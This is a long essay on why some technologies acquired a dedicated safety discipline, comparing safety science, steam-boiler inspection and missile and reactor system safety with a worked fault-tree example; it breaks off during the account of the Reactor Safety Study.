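# Which properties of a technology have historically led to a dedicated safety discipline

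## What a safety discipline is and what might explain one

A safety discipline is a field devoted to preventing harm from a technology, with its own methods, training, publications and jobs. Chemical engineering has one called process safety, which aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle hazardous materials. Bridge building does not have one. The engineers who design a bridge also make sure that it stands, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, has pointed out that this job isn't left to a separate group of engineers. A collapsing bridge can kill people just as a burning refinery can, so danger alone does not explain why only chemical engineering has a separate safety discipline.

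Where people draw the boundary of a field affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them governments consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) add in *What Is AI Safety?* that these effects grow stronger once a field has its own journals, conferences, funders and departments.

### Five signs and four outcomes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to define the safety field for artificial intelligence by its aim: a research project belongs to it if the project aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That test is too loose for comparing technologies. Much of what a bridge engineer calculates aims at keeping the bridge up, so most of bridge engineering would count as a safety discipline. Five signs that an outsider can check work better:

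- methods of its own, such as procedures for listing a system's hazards (states that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has yet followed) and for estimating how likely each one is;
- a journal or a regular series of conferences;
- formal training, for example a degree course or a university chair;
- a professional body;
- posts independent of design, held by people who answer for safety and do not draw up the product themselves.

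General workplace safety shows all five. Its practitioners have methods for identifying hazards and analysing risks. Its main journal began in 1976 as the *Journal of Occupational Accidents* and became *Safety Science* in 1991. Andrew Hale, one of its best-known academics, helped to found a Department of Safety and Hygiene at Aston University in Britain and then became professor of safety science at Delft in the Netherlands, according to History of OSH's *Professor Andrew Hale*. Australia has a professional institute that certifies practitioners, and many companies have safety departments. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) offers a useful test for the posts. It uses "safety work" for what safety practitioners do or direct others to do, and observes that much of this work happens only because safety is a concern in its own right, since the business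 could reach its goals without that work.

However, workplace safety is not specific to any one technology. A safety officer who checks harnesses on a bridge site works in that profession but plays no part in ensuring that the girders will hold. Many safety officers can therefore work with a technology that has no safety discipline of its own.

The signs of a safety discipline rarely appear all at once, and a technology may show only two or three of them for decades. Most cases fall into one of four outcomes.

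| Outcome | Who does the safety work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate field | Specialists who show most of the five signs | Process safety |
| Specialism inside the parent field | Engineers of the technology who concentrate on one kind of failure and write for their colleagues | Research on airframe stability |
| Absorbed into ordinary practice | Every designer, through standard courses and design rules | Bridge design |
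| None | Nobody in particular; makers and users respond to failures as they come | Many technologies in their first years |

The airframe example comes from Rae and colleagues. They place such research outside safety science, even though it bears on safety, because its main readers are airframe engineers. They treat writing software that matches its specification the same way.

Absorption and absence are easy to confuse because neither produces a journal or a job title. Teaching and design rules provide the evidence to tell them apart. Engelsman's *TU Delft Safety & Security Institute* reports that safety has been part of the curriculum of every faculty at Delft University of Technology since the faculties began. It also repeats a legend that Roman bridge builders stood under their bridges while the first carriage crossed. True or not, the legend illustrates absorption, since the people who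 built the bridge were also responsible for its safety.

### The dispute over safety as a discipline

Delft also has a separate safety science group. A 1978 symposium there discussed what a university could contribute to safety in society, and a chair in safety science followed in 1984, according to TU Delft's *Over de Sectie Veiligheidskunde*. In *System in safety*, Hale and de Kroes (1997) looked back on the chair's first ten years and asked whether a separate discipline could add anything to what the technical faculties already taught and researched. They noted that companies and governments were having the same debate about whether to keep separate safety departments.

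Much of their group's research looked for parallels between fields of application, such as different kinds of transport, the workplace and the environment. They treated safety as a problem that people solve at three levels at once: the individual job, the company, and society with its governments and industries. The strongest case for a separate chair is that it can find parallels between fields. A shipbuilding faculty can teach ship safety well but has no reason to notice that railway engineers have met the same problem. Delft's experience lends this some support. Safety had been absorbed into every faculty without connecting them, and Pieter van Gelder, a former director of the university's safety institute, told Engelsman that until about ten years earlier Delft had "separate islands of safety culture".

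Researchers aired doubts about the field itself in an August 2014 special issue of *Safety Science*, which included the editorial *The foundations of safety science* (Le Coze, Pettersen and Reiman, 2014). *Is safety a subject for science?* (Hollnagel, 2014) asked whether safety is a suitable subject for a science, rather than the usual question of whether safety research is properly scientific. People ordinarily define safety by the accidents that happen when it is missing, but Hollnagel wanted researchers to study situations in which nothing goes wrong. Another contribution, *Issues in safety science* (2014), argued that although accident inquiries exist to produce lessons for the future, finding the causes of one accident does not by itself show how to prevent the next. A recommendation needs further evidence from outside the case.

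Three founders of the Delft group, Stoop, de Kroes and Hale, replied in *Safety science, a founding fathers' retrospection* (2017). They translated the group's founding documents into English and set out the three cornerstones it had chosen in 1978: work across disciplines, an orientation towards solving problems, and a systems approach. They read the 2014 debate as an identity crisis in occupational safety and the social sciences. From their experience in transport, they pointed to accident investigation and systems engineering as working feedback loops through which designers learn from failure. They asked for mutual recognition among the contributing sciences, which together make up a "distinct, multidisciplinary activity". The three have a stake in the answer and draw heavily on their own careers, but their reply does establish that the group had its own programme from the start. It is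 harder to establish whether that programme has produced tested knowledge.

Rae and colleagues criticise a recurring pattern in which safety researchers borrow an idea from a neighbouring field, industry adopts it before anyone has tested it, and a large literature then elaborates it without finding out whether it works. One of their examples is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Practitioners and regulators rely on safety cases in almost every safety-critical industry. In a 2016 review, after twenty years of academic discussion, some of the original researchers and their co-authors were still calling for research into the effectiveness of safety cases. Rae and colleagues judge the field by whether its theories make new predictions that come true, which is arguably a hard standard for an applied subject, but the lack of evaluations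 would be a serious fault by a softer standard too.

Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues are more positive in *The future of safety science* (2020). They see a tremendous improvement over about 150 years in the understanding of accidents and the reduction of harm. It is unclear how much of the reduction is due to safety specialists, since machines and jobs also changed over that period. Sidney Dekker, who wrote the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), takes a position between the two. He cites a description of safety science as a "messy field" without a uniform paradigm, but concludes that it has the standing of a social science, though a preliminary and flawed one.

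The dispute matters for a historical comparison mainly because the five signs show only whether a community of specialists exists, not whether it makes anything safer. A technology with a safety discipline may be no safer than one whose ordinary designers handle safety well.

### Four properties of the technology

One family of explanations looks to the technology itself. Four properties come up most often, and each is a matter of degree.

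A technology is unpredictable to the extent that its designers cannot say beforehand how it will behave in use. In an industrial plant, for example, a stuck valve and a false gauge reading can combine into a state that nobody anticipated. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on such combinations. According to the summary in *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021), accidents are inevitable in the long run where failures interact in unexpected ways and the parts are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Other researchers responded with studies of organisations that run such systems with few accidents. Perrow's theory addresses why accidents happen, and would need a further step to explain why a profession forms around them.

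Opacity is the degree to which people cannot find out why a technology behaves as it does, even after the event. A large neural network is opaque because its developers can read every number inside it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. A technology can be unpredictable without being opaque. The space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal as a backup to the first, but both seals depended on the weather, and both failed at the launch in 1986. Investigators could still establish why the backup failed.

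Autonomy is the degree to which the technology acts, spreads or adapts without a person directing each step. An engineered microbe that multiplies after escaping from a laboratory has considerable autonomy, even though it has no intentions.

Scale of harm means the harm that one failure can do, not the yearly total from many small failures. Cars rank low on this measure because a single crash seldom kills more than a few people, even though road crashes kill far more people each year than explosions at chemical plants do.

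### Five rival explanations

Other explanations give less weight to how the technology behaves and more to what people can learn, who suffers and who applies pressure.

Several conditions might explain why a technology gets a dedicated safety discipline. Learning by trial and error, which means letting the technology fail, finding the cause and changing the design, may be impossible or too damaging. The harm may fall on third parties, who neither use the technology nor profit from it and so cannot protect themselves by staying away. A highly visible disaster may turn a danger that people had tolerated into a public scandal. Insurers or lawmakers may demand inspections and proofs of safety that only specialists can supply. Or safety work may be easy to separate from the work of making the technology function, so that different groups can do each.

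A space probe illustrates the first of these. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence by a physicist who had worked in engineering research, describes a sensor for a spacecraft that was to fly into the sun's corona. Engineers could test the sensor against heat and radiation on the ground, but it had to work the first time it entered the corona, with "no do-overs".

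Separability comes closest to the puzzle about bridges. A bridge has to stand up to work at all, so an engineer who neglects its strength has not finished the design. A chemical plant, however, can make its product for years with a faulty relief valve. According to 80,000 Hours, Pushmeet Kohli, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, thinks making AI systems robust and reliable is no more a side project than keeping a bridge standing. If he is right, separability would not easily explain a separate safety field for AI.

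Historians and sociologists of safety have gathered a fair amount of evidence that disasters and outside pressure help explain why safety disciplines form. Haavik credits a run of accidents, including the Bhopal gas release and the loss of Challenger, with drawing social scientists into safety research in the 1980s. But Dekker says that in the 1950s and 1960s engineers had already developed system safety, the analysis of a whole system's hazards from the design stage on. The later disasters therefore enlarged and redirected an existing field, which is weaker evidence that disasters create fields. Dekker also describes a long interplay in the early twentieth century among concerned citizens, politicians, scientists, regulators and insurers, who focused first on mines, factories, railways and steamships.

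Bieder (2021), in *Safety science*, found mixed motives in a more recent case. She interviewed 15 people who had taken part in safety research or practice before or during the rise of safety management systems, the company-wide procedures through which managers assign and check responsibility for safety. Most groups involved had reasons beyond safety for wanting the new approach, and the wider economic and political climate favoured it. The evidence is limited to 15 people's recollections of one tool within an existing field. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that every new safety institution is a response to the technology's dangers.

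### A rule for comparing cases

A single case will often fit several explanations equally well, because a technology whose failures do great harm is also one where trial and error does too much damage and where failures make the news. Timing helps to distinguish between them. A property such as opacity may be present from the first prototype, but a disaster or a statute has a date, and it can hardly have caused a field that was already forming by then.

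A fair comparison uses what people knew about each technology just before its safety field formed. Specialists spend their careers discovering and publishing hazards, so a technology with a safety discipline comes to look more dangerous and complicated than it did to its early builders. Using that later knowledge would make the hazards seem to explain why the field formed, even though the field's own work uncovered them. A field seldom starts on a single day. Delft's symposium, for example, came in 1978 and its chair in 1984. The safest marker of a field's start is the earliest of the five signs that lasted.

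The comparison also has to include technologies that never acquired a safety discipline. Even if every technology with a discipline could kill hundreds of people in one accident, scale of harm might not be the cause, because technologies without a discipline might be just as dangerous. Steam boilers, missiles and reactors, chemical plants, biotechnology, bridges, cars, software and cryptography span about two centuries and had varied outcomes. Eight cases are too few to measure how much each of nine explanations matters, but they can rule some out as general laws. A condition is not necessary if even one field formed without it, and not sufficient if even one technology met it and no field formed.

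## Steam boilers

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam to drive an engine. Explosions were rare in the eighteenth century because engineers kept the pressure low. James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton ran their engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less fuel, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to burst. His patent expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon introduced high-pressure engines. By the mid-1850s, steamboats on the Mississippi and Ohio usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch (Bernhardt, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, 2008).

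Watt warned the public about high-pressure steam and told his fellow engineers that they were personally responsible for safety. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, describes his campaign in an essay comparing boilers with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt also had a business to protect, and Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were exaggerating accidents in newspapers and private letters. Accidents did happen, however. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills on a boiler that exploded at Greenwich in September 1803. The boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Leveson thinks that publicity about such accidents and Watt's campaign slowed the spread of high-pressure steam in England. They could not stop it, because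 plenty of other engineers, many untrained, were willing to take the risk.

### Engines improved faster than boilers

Engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in the cylinder and how strong an engine's parts had to be. They knew much less about the boiler, including how pressure built up inside it and how corrosion weakened the metal.

Most of the destructive energy in a boiler explosion was in the hot water. Marten drew on his experience as chief engineer of an English boiler insurer to explain the process in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872). Water under pressure stays liquid well above its ordinary boiling point. When a plate tears, the pressure drops and part of the water turns to steam at once, which widens the tear and hurls the pieces outwards. At 60 pounds per square inch, each cubic foot of water had the explosive effect of about a pound of gunpowder.

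The explosions were so violent that many people looked for a more exotic cause than steam pressure. Some thought the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then detonated. Others blamed electricity, or cold water flashing into steam on red-hot plates. Until the 1880s, the only official investigation of an explosion on land in Britain was the coroner's inquest, which took place only if somebody had died. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that neither jurors nor most witnesses understood boilers and that the verdict was almost always accidental death. As a result, people often could not find out why a boiler had burst.

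Marten tried to replace theories about boiler explosions with records. By 1866 he had catalogued 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people, and sorted them by supposed cause.

| Supposed cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded plates and rivets | 145 |
| Excess pressure, often from wedged or overweighted safety valves | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, mostly too weak | 119 |
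| Too little water, or scale keeping water off the plates | 114 |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 |
| Uncertain | 397 |

He warned that many of these attributions were probably wrong. Even so, they suggest that the explosions came from defects somebody could have found, rather than from mysterious forces. Two boilers exploded together at Aberaman in Wales in 1864 after corrosive water from iron mines had eaten into their plates for about eight years. People had seen the corrosion and judged it harmless.

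### Why safety valves and fusible plugs failed

Boiler makers responded to public pressure with two devices. A safety valve releases steam when the steam pressure passes a set level. A fusible plug is a piece of soft metal that should melt when the boiler overheats.

Neither could do much for a boiler that had become too weak for its normal load. About three in five of the explosions to which Marten could assign a cause came from worn plates, faulty construction or collapsing tubes. A valve set to open above the working pressure would have stayed shut in many of those cases. Some valves also sat on the steam pipe where closing the pipe cut them off from the boiler, just when they were most needed.

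Designers had also assumed that operators would be careful and competent. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes workers putting bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

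Ignorance was part of the problem, but American steamboat engineers also often disabled safety valves because the valves limited the bursts of power they needed against strong currents. A boat without that power could hit the rocks, and Bernhardt notes that such collisions had drowned many more passengers than boiler explosions had killed.

Fusible metal was tried again in the 1850s, when the US Treasury had an automatic "safety guard" fitted to hundreds of steamboats. An alloy in the guard was supposed to melt at a known temperature and warn the engineer. Government chemists struggled to make an alloy that melted reliably at that temperature. The engineers saw the guard as a nuisance and a threat to their control of the machinery, and they forced its withdrawal by the early 1860s.

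### From inquiries to an effective law

The British Parliament set up a select committee in 1817, after a cast-iron boiler with one side too thin exploded in London in 1815. The committee recommended that boilers be made of wrought iron instead of cast iron or copper, be inspected and tested, and have two safety valves each. The proposals were sensible, but the government had no engineers to carry out inspections, and nothing came of them.

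The first deadly steamboat boiler explosion in the United States happened in June 1816 aboard the Washington, during its trial run in Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Philadelphia's city council investigated the problem at about the same time, but the state legislature did not act on its report. In 1824, a congressional bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers also failed.

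The explosion of the steamboat Helen McGregor near Memphis in 1830, which killed about 60 people, led the U.S. Treasury to fund experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts and applied science. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. From 1830 to 1836, a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache tested popular theories of why boilers exploded, and blew up boilers in a quarry. The researchers showed that water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler, and that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. When they injected water into a boiler full of overheated steam, the pressure fell instead of rising sharply, and more water made it fall further.

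These results spread slowly. The institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, as Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi note in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994). In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report that quoted it at length, but old explanations persisted. In an account of the steamboat deaths of 1860, Scientific American repeated the view that a boat had exploded at Chicago because somebody had pumped water into an overheated boiler.

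Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, soon after an explosion on the steamboat Moselle killed 151 people near Cincinnati. The law required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only income was the five-dollar fee that boat owners paid for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

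The Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The death toll is uncertain. Bernhardt cites a 1993 recount of 2,221 deaths for roughly the same years, while Langlois and colleagues quote an older estimate of 3,270.

The much stronger law of 1852 created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors could license engineers and pilots and order changes at any time. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level, a test that could expose a weak boiler without a steam explosion. Each boat needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and an adequate water supply for its boilers. Congress also capped the working pressure, but Bernhardt reports that crews often ignored the limit.

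Langlois and colleagues tested whether these laws worked by estimating explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. They found no effect from the 1838 law and a clear effect from the stronger 1852 law. By their yearly figures, the average rate fell from about 45 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29 to about 9 in 1847–51, then to about 2 in 1853–60. They estimate that if the trend before the 1852 law had continued, the rate would have been more than four times as high as it was in 1853, but less than twice as high in 1860.

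Part of the improvement around 1852 may have come from better equipment. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the old water pumps ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated. An independently driven pump, which crews called the "doctor", solved this problem and came into wide use just before 1852. The law still looks effective, but the industry had already been getting safer for decades.

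### Inspectors, insurers and the boiler code

Boiler safety on land developed differently in Britain. Bartrip's figures show deaths from stationary boilers rising from 3 in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. More boilers and better records explain some of the increase, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines.

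Fairbairn founded an inspection association in Manchester in January 1855, with 271 steam users as members. Its inspectors regularly examined boilers for a fee and wrote reports. He wanted to make boilers safer and to remove any pretext for government inspection. The association offered no compensation if an inspected boiler burst. The Steam Boiler Assurance Company, founded in 1859, won customers by combining inspection with insurance. The Manchester association objected that insurance encouraged carelessness, but competition forced it to offer a financial guarantee in 1864.

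Insurance gave the inspecting company a financial stake in the boiler's safety, though often a small one. Many owners bought a nominal policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at risk the insurer sometimes didn't inspect. If an inspector found a dangerous boiler, his company could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down. In 1870 fewer than one in five British boilers had independent inspection, and the owners who paid for it may already have been more careful than the rest.

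The inspectors contributed knowledge of how boilers aged. Marten argued that any boiler, however well built, would become dangerous in time, and that only regular examination inside and out would reveal the danger. He thought a water-pressure test was not enough, because badly corroded boilers had withstood one at twice their working pressure. His company sold inspections, so he had an interest in recommending them, but his collection of accident records supported the advice with evidence that earlier theories had lacked.

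Parliament did not make inspection of land boilers compulsory in this period. A select committee rejected the idea in 1871, fearing that it would weaken owners' sense of responsibility, and private inspection companies lobbied against later bills. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 only required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade investigate them. Yet annual deaths from boiler explosions fell from 82 in 1870 to 33 in 1885, while the use of boilers grew rapidly.

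Leveson attributes this fall to the enforcement of high standards in Britain, but that is hard to reconcile with the absence of compulsory inspection. Bartrip lists other possible causes, including mild steel, machine riveting, private inspection, better medical care and an 1880 law on employers' liability, but does not settle how much each contributed.

American steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, though these totals are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country. In March of that year, an old backup boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then appointed a five-member board, which published boiler rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

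The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880 and issued a code for testing boilers in 1884. More than 2,000 boilers exploded during the society's first decade, but its founders mainly wanted a place to exchange technical information, as the society acknowledges in *The True Harnessing of Steam*. It formed a boiler code committee in 1911 and published the first Boiler Code in 1915. The code turned accumulated experience into common rules for building boilers and setting their working pressures. Some manufacturers fought the pressure limits, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. State legislatures later wrote the code into law.

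### An inspection profession without a separate science

Boiler inspection clearly showed two of the five signs of a safety discipline. Inspectors had their own methods, and many held posts independent of boiler designers and builders. The other signs were weaker. Marten presented his findings to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, and the Franklin Institute published its study in a general journal of applied science. A proposal for a federal academy of steam technology failed, and the 1852 licences were for engine operators, not safety specialists.

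The code made most of this knowledge part of ordinary engineering again, because any competent designer could follow its rules on materials and construction. The first edition had 114 pages. The code later grew to 28 books, written by volunteers whom ASME draws from metallurgy, chemistry, civil engineering and other fields as well as mechanical engineering. Inspection remained a profession, attached to a branch of engineering that had absorbed most of the safety work.

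The history of steam boilers suggests that neither foreseeing a danger nor experiencing disasters is enough to produce a safety field. Watt had warned of explosions by the time his patent expired in 1800, but lasting systems of inspection began only in 1852 on American steamboats and in 1855 in Manchester. Earlier disasters had led to the 1817 committee, whose advice nobody carried out, and to the weak law of 1838.

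Opacity does not explain this sequence well. Boilers were hardest to understand in the first decades of the century, when no inspection profession existed. Inspection became effective after experiments and accident records had given inspectors some idea of what to look for. As understanding improved, engineers could write much of it into a code, which reduced the need for a separate research field.

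## Missiles and nuclear reactors

The engineers who built the first American ballistic missiles and nuclear power stations had far less experience to draw on than boiler inspectors, who could learn from more than a thousand recorded explosions. The engineers also could not safely wait to gain more. The Air Force had 71 Atlas F missiles, an early type. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States in 1975, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. Safety specialists with their own methods still emerged in both fields.

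Missiles and nuclear reactors are a test of whether a safety discipline forms when a single failure could be intolerable, so engineers cannot rely on operating experience to show that the technology is safe. Government funding complicates the test because the state, which bought the missiles and sponsored nuclear power, could pay for safety specialists and require contractors to employ them.

### From "fly, fix, fly" to system safety

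Aircraft designers had long relied on trial and error, which they called "fly, fix, fly". This was good at preventing repeat accidents, but losses were heavy. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and that 8,547 people died in them. Pilots received most of the blame.

The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces system safety to two papers from 1946. In one, William Stieglitz was already arguing that safety, like aerodynamics, was "a specialized subject" that an ordinary engineer could not be expected to master. He wanted every aircraft manufacturer to have a safety group with the same standing as its stress analysts.

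Missiles had no pilots, so their failures could not be blamed on pilot error. When the Air Force developed the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, it made each designer and manager responsible for the safety of their own part, much as in bridge building. It was also in a hurry. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that all the Air Force's ballistic missiles went through "concurrent development", in which the stages of a project overlap. That left little time to learn from one stage before starting the next.

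Many of the problems arose where one engineer's work met another's. The designers of one silo's elevator had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it, but had not considered that after an exercise the crew would have to lower it still full of fuel. The first time a crew tried, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. The explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100 feet. At another site, a hydraulic failure dropped a 120-ton door and killed five people.

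Four Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Investigators found so many other faults that the Air Force retired the whole system and brought forward its successor, the Minuteman.

The dates make it doubtful that these explosions created system safety. The Air Force's missile division opened a system safety office in July 1960 and published its first safety specification in April 1962. Leveson does not date the explosions, and they may well have come too late to prompt either step. Earlier accidents probably did contribute. TU Delft's *History of Safety Science* mentions missiles that exploded in New Jersey in 1958, and Lewis and Haug, in *The System Safety Handbook*, think silo accidents before Minuteman were part of the incentive.

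The harm a single failure could cause explains the discipline's origin better than the number of deaths does. Engineers had complained since 1946 about "fly, fix, fly", the practice of correcting designs after accidents, and thousands of people had died in aircraft. But the first Air Force contract to require a system safety programme was for a nuclear missile. Leveson says the Department of Defense found the old method too costly in general and unacceptable for nuclear weapons. *History of System Safety* (2018) says these systems had to be "first-time safe".

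### A military standard and a new profession

The 1962 specification required contractors to look for hazards while a missile was still being designed, and to classify them by severity. Engineers were first to try to eliminate a hazard through the design, then to add a safety device, then a warning device, and to rely on special procedures only as a last resort. The history of boilers supports this order, since workers could disable a safety valve by weighing it down with a few bricks.

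In a later case from the Air Force handbook, a safety engineer doing such an analysis for the PAVE LOW helicopter discovered that if a radar circuit lost voltage, the system would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot. He knew that two other aircraft used the same system, so he checked with their engineers. All three types stopped flying certain low-level missions until the fault was corrected.

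NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) defines system safety as concerned with losses in general, including deaths, destroyed property and failed missions. This broad definition suited the armed forces, because an accident could destroy an expensive weapon without killing anyone.

In autumn 1962 the Minuteman programme made system safety a contract deliverable. A 1963 specification extended the approach to aircraft, spacecraft and electronics, and in 1966 the Department of Defense required it in all development contracts. The military standard MIL-STD-882, issued in 1969, applied to all the services and covered a system's whole life.

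TU Delft links the end of "fly, fix, fly" to the Apollo fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. That fits NASA's history, since the agency had concentrated on the safety of its workers until then, but the Air Force had abandoned the approach about five years earlier.

A profession developed alongside the rules. According to the International System Safety Society, Roger Lockwood of the University of Southern California founded it as the Aerospace System Safety Society on 1 December 1963, and its journal, *Hazard Prevention*, began in 1965. His university started a master's programme in 1964 that led to graduate courses in system safety, and the University of Washington offered a short course in 1965. System safety therefore had all five signs of a discipline within about five years of the first office opening, whereas boiler inspection never acquired all five.

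It is harder to establish whether the new specialists prevented accidents. The Air Force handbook compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. Material failure caused 9.52 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, and 5.77 in the F-14, which had one. But the F-14 was also a newer design from a different contractor, and the handbook states that the comparison proves nothing.

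### How a fault tree works

In 1962 Bell Labs developed fault trees for the Minuteman programme. According to TU Delft, the Air Force wanted to prevent an accidental launch, which nobody could study by waiting for examples. A fault tree breaks such an event down into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. An analyst builds one in four steps:

1. Name the event to prevent, called the top event.
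2. List its immediate causes. If all of them must happen together, join them with an AND gate. If any one is enough, use an OR gate.
3. Break each cause down in the same way, until every branch ends in something with a known failure rate, such as a sticking valve.
4. Work back up the tree. At an AND gate, multiply the probabilities, provided the causes are independent. At an OR gate, add them, which is accurate enough when they are small.

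Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and either can supply all the cooling water the reactor needs. The top event is that no water arrives. Both pumps must fail for this to happen, so the tree starts with an AND gate.

An OR gate beneath each pump joins three causes of failure. In every 1,000 demands, the motor fails 6 times, a valve sticks 3 times, and a maintenance mistake disables the pump once. That makes 10 failures, or 1 in 100 demands. If the two pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100).

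If the same crew services both pumps and makes the same mistake on each, that mistake disables both pumps at once. It causes a tenth of each pump's failures, so it alone leaves the reactor without water once in 1,000 demands. The other failures, at 9 in 1,000 for each pump, coincide only about once in 12,000 demands. The combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, more than ten times the first estimate.

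Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding more identical equipment does little to prevent it:

| Identical pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures strike every pump |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A second pump of a different design, serviced by a different crew, could help more than a third identical one. Common-cause failures have happened in reactors. A shared defect disabled the relays meant to shut down a West German reactor, and in 2011 a tsunami knocked out emergency power at the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactor cores melted.

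### Designing for the worst credible accident

Reactor safety began with distance. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a committee of independent experts in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, gives the committee's formula for the empty zone around a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A 250-megawatt reactor therefore needed a zone with a radius of 5 miles. The committee justified its caution by citing its own lack of knowledge. The rule soon proved unworkable. Even at Hanford, a remote site in Washington state where reactors made plutonium for weapons, the zones extended beyond the site boundary.

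Designers relied instead on the "maximum credible accident," later called the design-basis accident. They listed the events they considered credible, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power, and had to show that the plant could cope with each. They could leave out events they judged too unlikely, such as a meteor strike. Several independent barriers backed up the design, the last being a containment building.

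This approach did not require anyone to calculate a probability, but somebody still had to decide which accidents were credible. Attempts to quantify that judgement went badly. In 1953 General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed estimating the chance of a disaster by combining the chances of the small malfunctions leading up to it. The company gave up within eight months. Its statisticians and reactor engineers did not understand each other's fields, and nobody could think of all the ways a reactor might fail.

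The consequences of an accident were easier to estimate than its probability. While Congress was considering a law on compensation for reactor accidents in 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The commission polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

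A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown, according to Wellock (2021) in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. One attempt to estimate the probability from operating data could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another gave figures as low as one in 10 quadrillion. The commission's staff thought the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the update.

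In 1966 advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that engineers could no longer argue that containment would hold in every case. They had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was very improbable, which required a way to estimate the probability.

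The estimates that followed varied widely. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser at the commission, called "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain, who allowed for common-cause failures, put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

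### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1972 a senator had asked to see the unpublished update, a court had ordered the commission to consider a wider range of hazards, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted reasons for the commission's claim that the worst accidents were not credible. The commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of accident probabilities and consequences. The study's timing owes more to this outside pressure than to any accident. Wellock shows that several commissioners hoped it would reassure the public and bury the Brookhaven figures.

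About 60 people worked on the study over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen by using a logical model to combine the failure rates of parts. An event tree started with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen as each safety system worked or failed. Fault trees were used to calculate the probability that each system would fail.

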